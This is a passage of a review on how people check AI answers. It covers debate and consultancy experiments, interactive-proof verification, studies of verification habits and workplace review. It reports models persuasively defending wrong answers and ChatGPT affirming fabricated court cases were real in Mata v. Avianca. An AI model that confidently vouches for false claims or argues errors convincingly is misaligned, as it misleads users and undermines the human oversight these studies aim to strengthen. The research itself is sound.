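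*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that asking one chatbot for advice has the structure of a consultancy. But the consultants in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use gives the answer it favours. Its mistakes may be rarer and concentrated in hard questions, and it may defend them more convincingly than a falsehood it was told to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) came closer to ordinary use by giving human judges a consultant that chose its own side.

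Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, measured what changes when the adviser chooses which answer to defend. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as consultant and debater, and several equally capable or weaker LLMs as judges. To represent a free choice, they selected the cases in which the model was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

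Judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The conversation did not help them tell good advice from bad, so the third condition for catching an error was not met. Judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers the model had chosen than ones the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model's chosen errors were on harder questions. If so, testing with assigned errors makes consultancy look safer than it is.

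Adding an opponent made judges reject far more of the model's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Overall accuracy was lower than in consultancy on hidden-text questions. On other questions, it was about the same for the best judge and lower for weaker ones.

Under the break-even rule, a large rise in the catch rate can leave accuracy unchanged. If the model is right 84% of the time, it gives 5.25 right answers for every wrong one, so each percentage point added to the false override rate cancels 5.25 points added to the catch rate. If the model is right 71% of the time, each point cancels about 2.4.

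These results came from LLM judges, so they may not predict how a person would respond. They do show that beating consultancy with an assigned answer is a low standard, because debate did so on every type of task that Kenton and colleagues tested, including those where it gave judges no advantage over answering alone.

### When the judge is not missing a text

In the reading experiments, debate mainly supplied passages that the judge lacked. People who consult an LLM often have the same documents as the model but know less about the subject or find the reasoning hard. Kenton and colleagues tested this situation with questions on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge.

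The results depended on the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 but did not significantly help Gemini 1.0 Pro. It reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Even on tasks where the source text was hidden from the debate judges, judges who read the text did better. If the source is short enough to read, reading it is likely to be a better check than a debate.

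Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a newer experiment with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, served as debater and consultant. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as one in the history of supersonic aircraft. Roughly half of the participants held a false general belief that made the false statement more attractive.

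Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Participants answered before and after the exchange. Two of the groups that read a debate then discussed it, and the figures below show their answers before that discussion.

| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, with no discussion to follow | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
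| Debate, before discussion with two LLMs | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Carro and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the improvement was statistically significant. That result may exaggerate the benefit, because the group started below 50% and people who guessed again would also have improved on average. The final score corresponds to 53 right answers from 92 people, which is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap afterwards between this group and the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

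The other debate groups strengthen the case for some benefit. Accuracy across the three groups rose from about 48% to 59%, weighted by the group sizes that their percentages imply. The 59% is hard to explain by guessing. People also answered a related question correctly 58% of the time after reading a debate on a different point about the same topic, but this was not significantly above chance.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. After debates, confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who read a debate alone or before discussing it with others, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Combining people's separate answers and giving confident ones more weight produced the best result, 65%, but the researchers obtained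 it by reanalysing their data rather than by testing a new group.

This is the best evidence here about debates between recent models with human judges, and it supports modest expectations. It is consistent with *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while LLM judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped their participants more than it helped people in the COVID-19 study, who started out more accurate.

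Replacing the human judge with another AI is less promising. In Carro and colleagues' tests without an instructed belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The stronger judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, which left little room for improvement, but that can't explain Gemma's large drop.

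### Whether the truth has an advantage

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Their argument depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a debater makes a false claim, an equally capable opponent can expose it, so honesty should be the better strategy. Formal guarantees exist for some idealised versions of debate, but a real judge can still misunderstand a good refutation.

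When the debaters are equally skilled and one answer is true, the judge's accuracy is also the share of debates won by the side defending the true answer. That side won by about 7 to 1 in Khan and colleagues' debates and 5 to 1 in Michael and colleagues' human debates. In the first row of Carro and colleagues' results, the ratio was only 1.4 to 1, even though the debaters were much newer models. Defending the true answer was usually an advantage, but how much it helped varied greatly with the task.

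Debate probably favored the correct answer in the reading experiments partly because debaters could quote the text and software verified the quotations. An LLM judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, and more accurate when they removed the arguments and kept the quotations. Much of the correct side's advantage on this task therefore came from the evidence, while the arguments helped the incorrect side.

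Better debaters might increase the advantage of the side defending the right answer. In Khan and colleagues' tests with LLM judges, more persuasive models gained more when defending the right answer than the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found that the right side had an advantage on other tasks, but it did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and the gain from stronger debaters was small.

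Debate between AI systems partly addresses the worry about persuasive falsehoods. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Claude model that argued for wrong quiz answers had no opponent, and a second AI could have disputed its claims. But a reader who can't check either side may only be choosing between two fluent accounts. Carro and colleagues did not give their judges verified quotations, which may help explain their lower accuracy, though the questions and participants also differed.

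Two AIs may share a blind spot, especially if they are copies of the same model, but one can still find errors in the other's work. McAleese and colleagues developed CriticGPT from the same starting model as the ChatGPT that wrote the code it reviewed, and it found many bugs. Looking for a fault is a different task from producing an answer, and an opponent in a debate has a reason to examine premises that both AIs would otherwise accept.

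In the clinic example, an AI that had to argue for keeping the clinic open might ask what counts as a visit in the records. It could also quote any note in the file that contained the answer. But if neither AI knew about the telephone service, they could at best raise the question for the manager to answer.

Using different models may reduce shared errors. Carro and colleagues instructed some LLM judges to begin with a false belief and had them discuss debates in panels. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven different judges, while panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from using different models. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven had no reliable effect.

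In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive. But the models with false beliefs had been instructed to hold them, which may have made them more stubborn. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. These results are weak evidence against the idea that truth has an advantage in debates between trained opponents.

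A judge may also fail to understand the point that decides the case. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment missed clear arguments even in debates about short stories, and an argument about a drug trial could be much harder to follow. Waiting for the other side to reply before deciding would prevent some mistakes. Michael and colleagues hope that a judge who can't follow the argument will remain uncertain, but their judges were overconfident when they gave an answer more than a 90% chance.

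Whether debate helps also depends on the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. Carro and colleagues summarise *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. The same paper cites work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who tested four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but that success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger relative to its supervisor.

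All of these debate experiments also guaranteed that one of the two answers was right. A bakery owner who hears one AI argue for buying a van and another for leasing one could choose the better-supported side and still pay more than a courier would charge. A critic with no side to defend could suggest the courier if its instructions allow it to question the options as well as the arguments.

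## Checks that do not depend on the AI's word

A critic or debater gives the person another argument to judge, and they may be no better at judging it than the original answer. They can instead ask the AI for something they can test against records, arithmetic or another source the AI does not control.

### Clarification and evidence

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, uses the example of a conference organiser reviewing an LLM's schedule, which supposedly has no conflicts. A speaker called Lee appears in both a keynote and a panel, so the organiser asks, "Can Lee attend both sessions?" If the LLM replies that the two rooms are close together, it clarifies the plan but doesn't test it. If it instead points to the two entries, the organiser can see that the panel starts at 10:15, fifteen minutes before the keynote ends, and can confirm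 the conflict without relying on anything else the LLM says.

Clarification can help a person decide what to examine next, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc count a reply as evidence only when it leads to a check that a false claim has a known chance of failing, however the AI responds. A named source is therefore not evidence until someone opens it, and most of the chatbot answers that appealed to an authority gave no link.

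A check of this kind also avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. If an LLM gives a valid calculation that played no part in producing its answer, the calculation still shows that the answer is right, so the person can verify the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

### Help that makes an answer easier to verify

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. This would explain why explanations of loan predictions did not reduce overreliance, while a marked route through a large maze did, since people could check the route against the walls.

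The word "only" is open to objection. People often become more accurate just by following advice from an AI that is better at the task than they are, without verifying anything. They can also learn where a system tends to fail, as participants did when they predicted bike hires with a flawed model and then saw the true numbers. This helps them decide when to ignore the model, even if they can't verify a particular prediction. The thesis is more convincing as an account of why explanations so rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

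Another difficulty is that only part of a recommendation may be easy to verify. The organiser can quickly confirm Lee's two entries, then trust the other sessions without checking them. Whether a passed check justifies accepting the whole answer depends on how likely a wrong answer was to pass it.

### A conversation as an interactive proof

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover, which may be dishonest, tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions that the prover is unlikely to answer convincingly if the claim is false. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that never makes a mistake.

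Zhang, Foster and Sedoc adapt this to an AI prover and a human verifier who sometimes gets a check wrong. An honest AI can also fail to give the details that the person asked for. The review works as follows:

1. The person fixes the claim, the records, the maximum number of rounds and the amount of evidence needed for acceptance.
2. In each round, the person asks a question, and the AI supplies the requested details.
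3. The person carries out the check. A failed check ends the review with a rejection, and a passed check adds evidence.
4. The person accepts the claim as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold. If the rounds run out first, they reject it.

Clarifying questions use up rounds without adding evidence. A true claim can be rejected because of a mistake or a lack of time, so a rejection does not show that the claim is false.

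### What the two theorems guarantee

The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The number of the round |
| T | The maximum number of rounds |
| δ | The highest chance of accepting a false claim that the person will tolerate |
| qₘ | The highest chance that a false claim passes the check in round m when the person performs it correctly |
| cₘ | The lowest chance that the person performs that check correctly |
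| aₘ | The lowest chance that an honest AI gives a truthful reply with enough detail to pass |
| K | A number of rounds, no more than T, that is enough to reach the threshold if nothing goes wrong |

Allowing for human mistakes, the highest chance that a false claim passes round m is

pₘ = 1 − cₘ × (1 − qₘ)

The person catches a false claim when they do the check correctly and the check exposes the error. The formula makes the worst-case assumption that a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong.

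The evidence score starts at 1, and each pass divides it by pₘ. Passing a check therefore adds more evidence when a false claim would probably fail it. The person accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%.

**Theorem 1.** If the claim is false, the chance that the person accepts it within T rounds is at most δ, whatever the AI replies.

**Theorem 2.** If the claim is true and the AI is honest, the chance that the person accepts it is at least a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_Kc_K.

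The first theorem holds because a false claim's score can't grow on average. In each round, the score has at most a pₘ chance of being divided by pₘ, and otherwise it falls to zero. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 in a game that is fair or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, even if they can stop whenever they like.

The second theorem multiplies the probabilities that the AI and the person both do their part in every round. More checks therefore make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

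Both theorems require a fixed claim that is definitely true or false. The limit on human error must hold at every point in the conversation, even if the AI presents accurate details confusingly. An average success rate across many people and tasks doesn't show that it does. Theorem 1 also requires a justified value of qₘ but doesn't assume that the AI is honest. Theorem 2 requires the limit on the AI's failures, the assumption that a true claim never fails a correct check of an adequate reply, and enough rounds to reach the threshold. Neither theorem assumes that the rounds are independent.

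The guarantee covers one review of one claim. Chat users often ask for a new version when an answer fails, and each version starts a new review. If an AI produced ten wrong versions and each independently had the full 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 40%.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones by hand is laborious. Freivalds' check (1977) tests a claimed product without repeating the whole multiplication. To check that A × B = C, a person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the same column.

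In an invented example, matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product AB has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI gives (4, 6) and (10, 13).

| Random column | A × (B × column) | C × column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

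The wrong number is in the second column of C, so the check exposes it whenever the second entry of the random column is 1. With several wrong numbers, the errors can cancel out. But switching the entry that corresponds to a wrong number from 0 to 1 always changes the difference between the two sides, so the sides can match for at most one of the two values. A false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes five separate random checks with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

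If the person performs each check correctly 98% of the time and the AI's replies are always adequate, the highest chance that a false product passes one check rises from 50% to 51%.

| Number of checks | Highest chance that a false product passes them all | Chance that the person performs them all correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

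Five checks bring the chance of accepting a false product below 5%. Ten checks make that chance very small, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true product to 82%.

The checks save more work as the matrices get larger. For 20 by 20 matrices, five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for direct multiplication. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, direct multiplication takes about 67 times as much arithmetic as five checks.

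Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use the 20 by 20 case to show that small checks can meet targets that one complete check misses. With the same total effort, their five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and accept at least 91.1% of true products. The figures for direct multiplication are 6.2% and 93.8%, so it misses the 5% target for false acceptance. But the result depends on the mental load of each method, which they assumed rather than measured in people. Halving the assumed load of direct multiplication lowers its false acceptance to 3.4%, so it also meets both targets.

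### Checking a schedule

Random checks can be a poor choice when each one covers only a small part of the claim. Suppose a schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one. If the organiser draws a requirement at random, checks it and returns it to the list, each draw misses the broken one with probability 19/20. The chance that n draws all miss it is (19/20)ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 draws. Checking all 20 once takes about a third as many checks and is certain to reach the broken requirement.

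With five broken requirements, each draw misses them all with probability 15/20, and 11 draws are enough. Without repeats, nine are enough. But the organiser doesn't know in advance how many requirements are broken, so they should check the whole list to guard against a single fault.

Human error is another reason to prefer fewer checks. An organiser who performs each check correctly 98% of the time would complete all 20 without a mistake about 67% of the time, but all 59 only about 30% of the time. If a check fails, the organiser can repeat it before rejecting the schedule, although the theorems do not cover that extra step.

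The example in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has ten sessions and 100 requirements. If the organiser performs each check correctly 90% of the time, random draws need 332 passes to reach the 5% standard, but the budget allows only 20 rounds.

Random checks also don't follow up on suspicious details that come up in the conversation. An organiser can mix them with questions of their own choosing and keep a guarantee, as long as the AI can't tell which kind of question it is answering. The chosen questions add nothing to the guarantee, so if only a fifth of the rounds use a random draw, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663. But the theorem gives only a minimum level of protection, and the chosen questions may well find an error sooner in practice.

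### Requirements that nobody listed

Suppose the keynote needs a sign-language interpreter, but nobody put this on the list. The organiser could check all 20 requirements perfectly and still accept a schedule with no interpreter. Extra random draws wouldn't help, because every draw comes from the same list. A schedule whose only fault is the missing interpreter passes each check with probability 1, so a pass adds no evidence that the interpreter was scheduled.

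The matrix check has the same limit. It can show that C is the product of A and B, but not that A and B contain the right data. If B holds last year's prices, a correct product will still give the wrong budget. Likewise, the 30% fall in clinic visits would pass any check of the arithmetic, because the telephone consultations were never in the records.

A person therefore has to look for omissions before relying on the checks. The organiser could ask speakers what they need, or compare the list with one from an earlier conference. These steps can't contribute to the 5% guarantee because their chance of finding an omission is unknown, but they could find an error that the formal checks can't.

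### Simulations without people

The paper's simulations used two LLMs and no human participants. One model answered questions, and the other challenged it, then accepted or rejected the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder academic test. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first had never changed. It leaves out a pair of models that gave only eight wrong first answers on GPQA.

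| Answering model and checking model | Test | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

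Haiku's acceptance was good evidence of a right answer on the first test but not on the second. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the hardest answers. In a separate test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA, and Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them.

These results don't test the theorems, because the checking models didn't run prescribed checks or use the evidence threshold. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc acknowledge this and propose an experiment with people. One group would review the whole claim at once, another would make small checks using evidence laid out in advance, and a third would make the same checks but request the evidence through dialogue. Comparing the last two groups would show whether dialogue adds anything beyond the evidence itself.

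### Whether people can judge one step at a time

A 2020 experiment gives some reason to doubt small checks. William Saunders and colleagues tested factored evaluation, which divides an argument among several judges who each see only one step. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the method could flag some invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

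If judges independently assessed each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time, they would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. A step can also look reasonable by itself but be wrong in context. Comparing two times in a schedule avoids much of this difficulty because the organiser has a fixed record and a clear rule for what passes. Deciding whether one sentence supports another leaves more room for disagreement.

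### Whether a justification exposes an error

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure of how useful an AI's reasons are to someone checking its answer. The measure, error verifiability, is how well a justification enables a reader to judge whether the answer is correct.

Their score is readers' average accuracy across four groups of answers when they can see the justification. Answers are grouped by whether they are right and whether a reader judges them correctly without the justification. Each group counts equally, so a reader can't score well just by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Random judgements would score 0.5.

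The researchers tested 19 university students on competition-level mathematics problems. The students had passed a screening test and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. Each saw eight problems with only the AI's answer and eight with its justification as well. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is only about four judgements, so it doesn't show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

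Three LLMs judged the same answers. Without the justification, they were right 55% of the time when they replied immediately and 85% when they reasoned first. With the justification, they were right 85% of the time even when they replied immediately. The justification seems to have provided reasoning that the models had not done themselves, whereas the students could already solve many of the problems. This result may not apply to people who can't solve the problems, since they might find the justifications just as hard to assess.

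All of the paper's larger comparisons use LLM judges. Further training made two small models much more accurate but barely changed their error verifiability. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower on that measure, mainly because judges missed more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences makes faulty justifications more convincing. The models may also differ because a strong model's remaining mistakes occur on harder questions.

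More targeted training may do better. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2024 study by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model to produce solutions that a weaker AI verifier could check. Human raters with limited time also found those solutions easier to check.

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting the justifications. Using numbered steps, simpler language, a more formal style or less certain wording gave no consistent benefit. In mathematics, comparing the answer with several alternative answers from the model and pointing out where they disagreed raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

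Both successful methods added information that the original justification lacked, but that information came from AI models. A user would still be relying on an AI's word unless they could inspect the disagreement or look up the marked claim.

Layout may also matter more to people than to LLM judges, because an LLM can read a dense page without getting tired or losing its place. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which restructuring explanations into more readable formats helped people detect errors. An interface that lets someone open one step of the reasoning beside the relevant record could make that step much easier to check, though the person would still have to open the right step.

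### Whether people use the checks they have

People often don't use an independent source well, even when it is one click away. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

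Web search did not eliminate overreliance, and people checked answers mostly out of habit. Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI website on every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

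The chatbot's answers included working links to sources, but people reached only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited through those links. Most of their searching was therefore separate from the chatbot's choice of evidence. Even so, visiting more of these pages did not predict greater accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, so participants could easily find a page that supported the chatbot's wrong answer.

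Participants who generally consulted more AI tools besides the original chatbot were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a strategy. The evidence for it is weak, because a given participant did no better on questions where they used more of these tools than usual. Participants who used more of them may simply have been better at searching. The pattern was the opposite for the original chatbot, with people slightly more accurate on questions where they sent it more messages than they usually did.

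The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that gave the same information but added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, particularly when people face conflicting information. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth also had no clear effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some people who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

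Participants who knew more about how chatbots work were no more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong. People gave these ratings after answering, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had already decided.

Every participant could search the web, so the experiment can't show how much overreliance searching prevented. *The Decision to Verify* describes an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which found that web search reduced blind agreement with an AI's medical answers and improved accuracy. People with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

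Searching can also mislead people when no chatbot is involved. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, people who searched online to assess false or misleading news articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. A search result is independent of the AI, but it is a useful check only if it is less likely to support a false claim than a true one.

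## Human review at work

Most people in the experiments so far judged unfamiliar cases for a small payment. People at work may have information about a case that the AI lacks, and they may be held responsible for mistakes. They may also have more cases than they can read. There is less evidence about how well they perform than there is from laboratory studies, because nobody plants the errors and often nobody finds out which outputs were wrong.

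### People and AI together, on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

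| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
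| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better using only the stronger of the two. Two tasks from one set of experiments show how the result depends on whether people or the AI are more accurate alone. The AI was right on 73% of hotel reviews and 73% of bird photographs. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds, and with the AI's help they reached 69% and 90%. They overturned more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones on the reviews, but far more wrong answers than right ones on the birds.

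Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, human review will become a weaker safeguard as AI systems overtake people on more tasks. But in most of the experiments the person and the AI had the same information, and the experiments measured overall performance rather than how many errors people caught.

*Confirmation bias* notes that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain among the studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer evidence has not confirmed an improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard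 deviations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong. Still, the new set of studies barely overlaps with the old one and shows the same pattern.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the original meta-analysis. Only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people saw explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the plausible range included zero.

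No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Many workplaces also could not easily supply such feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

Researchers had a rare chance to study errors that nobody had planted at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of government data into a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation.

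The county later found that a software fault had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, for example by returning a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

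The clearest results concern scores that were too low. The table shows what happened to reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score | Reports that screeners sent for investigation | Investigated reports that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | Around 30% | 15% |

The last column covers a later stage, when the agency decided whether to open a case after a social worker had visited each family. Nervousness among screeners therefore does not fully explain the extra investigations. Among reports that should have had the highest-risk flag, screeners sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered the score by more than 12 points.

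Screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault. The difference is in the right direction but modest. A report flagged by mistake could deserve an investigation for other reasons, so the 57% is not a rate of missed errors.

The screeners had information that the faulty score lacked. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool never used, and they could look up the family's history in the county's data system, where it was still correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff, who have always had the score, would do as well.

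The screeners could have done all this without noticing that a score was wrong. Someone who formed a view from the call and the records, and gave the score only some weight, would have produced much the same pattern. The screeners did use the tool, since their decisions followed the correct scores more closely after the launch than before. But they apparently corrected individual cases without realising that the tool had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing screeners the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have led them to trust the tool's summary and stop opening the records.

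The study used past decisions, so it can't distinguish the effects of the phone call, the records, the training and the need for a supervisor's approval. It is good evidence that people at work can override an AI's errors without any dialogue with the system when they have separate information and use it routinely.

### Lawyers who asked the chatbot

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in New York, a passenger was suing an airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyer used ChatGPT for research, although he could have consulted a separate source, and filed a brief citing several court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court.

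The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was a real case, and it replied that it was. He then asked whether the others were fake, and it replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyer and a colleague submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

A wrong citation is one of the easiest hidden errors to expose, because a search of a legal database will reveal it. The lawyer met the first two conditions for catching such an error, since he asked a question and the question was about the error. The question didn't expose it because ChatGPT gave the same answer it would have given about a real case. Consultants faced a similar problem when GPT-4 defended its business advice, but they had no database to check it against.

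Such filings continued after the publicity. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and it had passed 500 entries worldwide by the end of 2025. The filers include many people who represented themselves and many lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file.

The list shows that people who are accountable for a court filing don't always check it. It can't show how often checking fails, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing or the error-free briefs they write with AI. It also leaves out invented citations that neither the other side nor the judge noticed.

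### More code than reviewers can read

Workload is easier to measure in software companies, which keep records of who reviewed what. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can question, amend or approve before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year.

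Output per developer doubled, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

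The shares understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before the surge, it would produce about 310 at the later rates, and the number with no human review would rise from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment would also rise, from 39 to about 65, but much more slowly than the total.

There was no visible collapse in code quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and after submitting an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals are also a poor test for hidden errors because a team can only reverse a change once someone has noticed the problem.

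Reviewers did not give AI-written changes less scrutiny than other changes. The researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The decline in review was a general effect of the volume of changes. The study covered one company that was enthusiastic about AI and had unlimited AI budgets, so other firms may see smaller effects.

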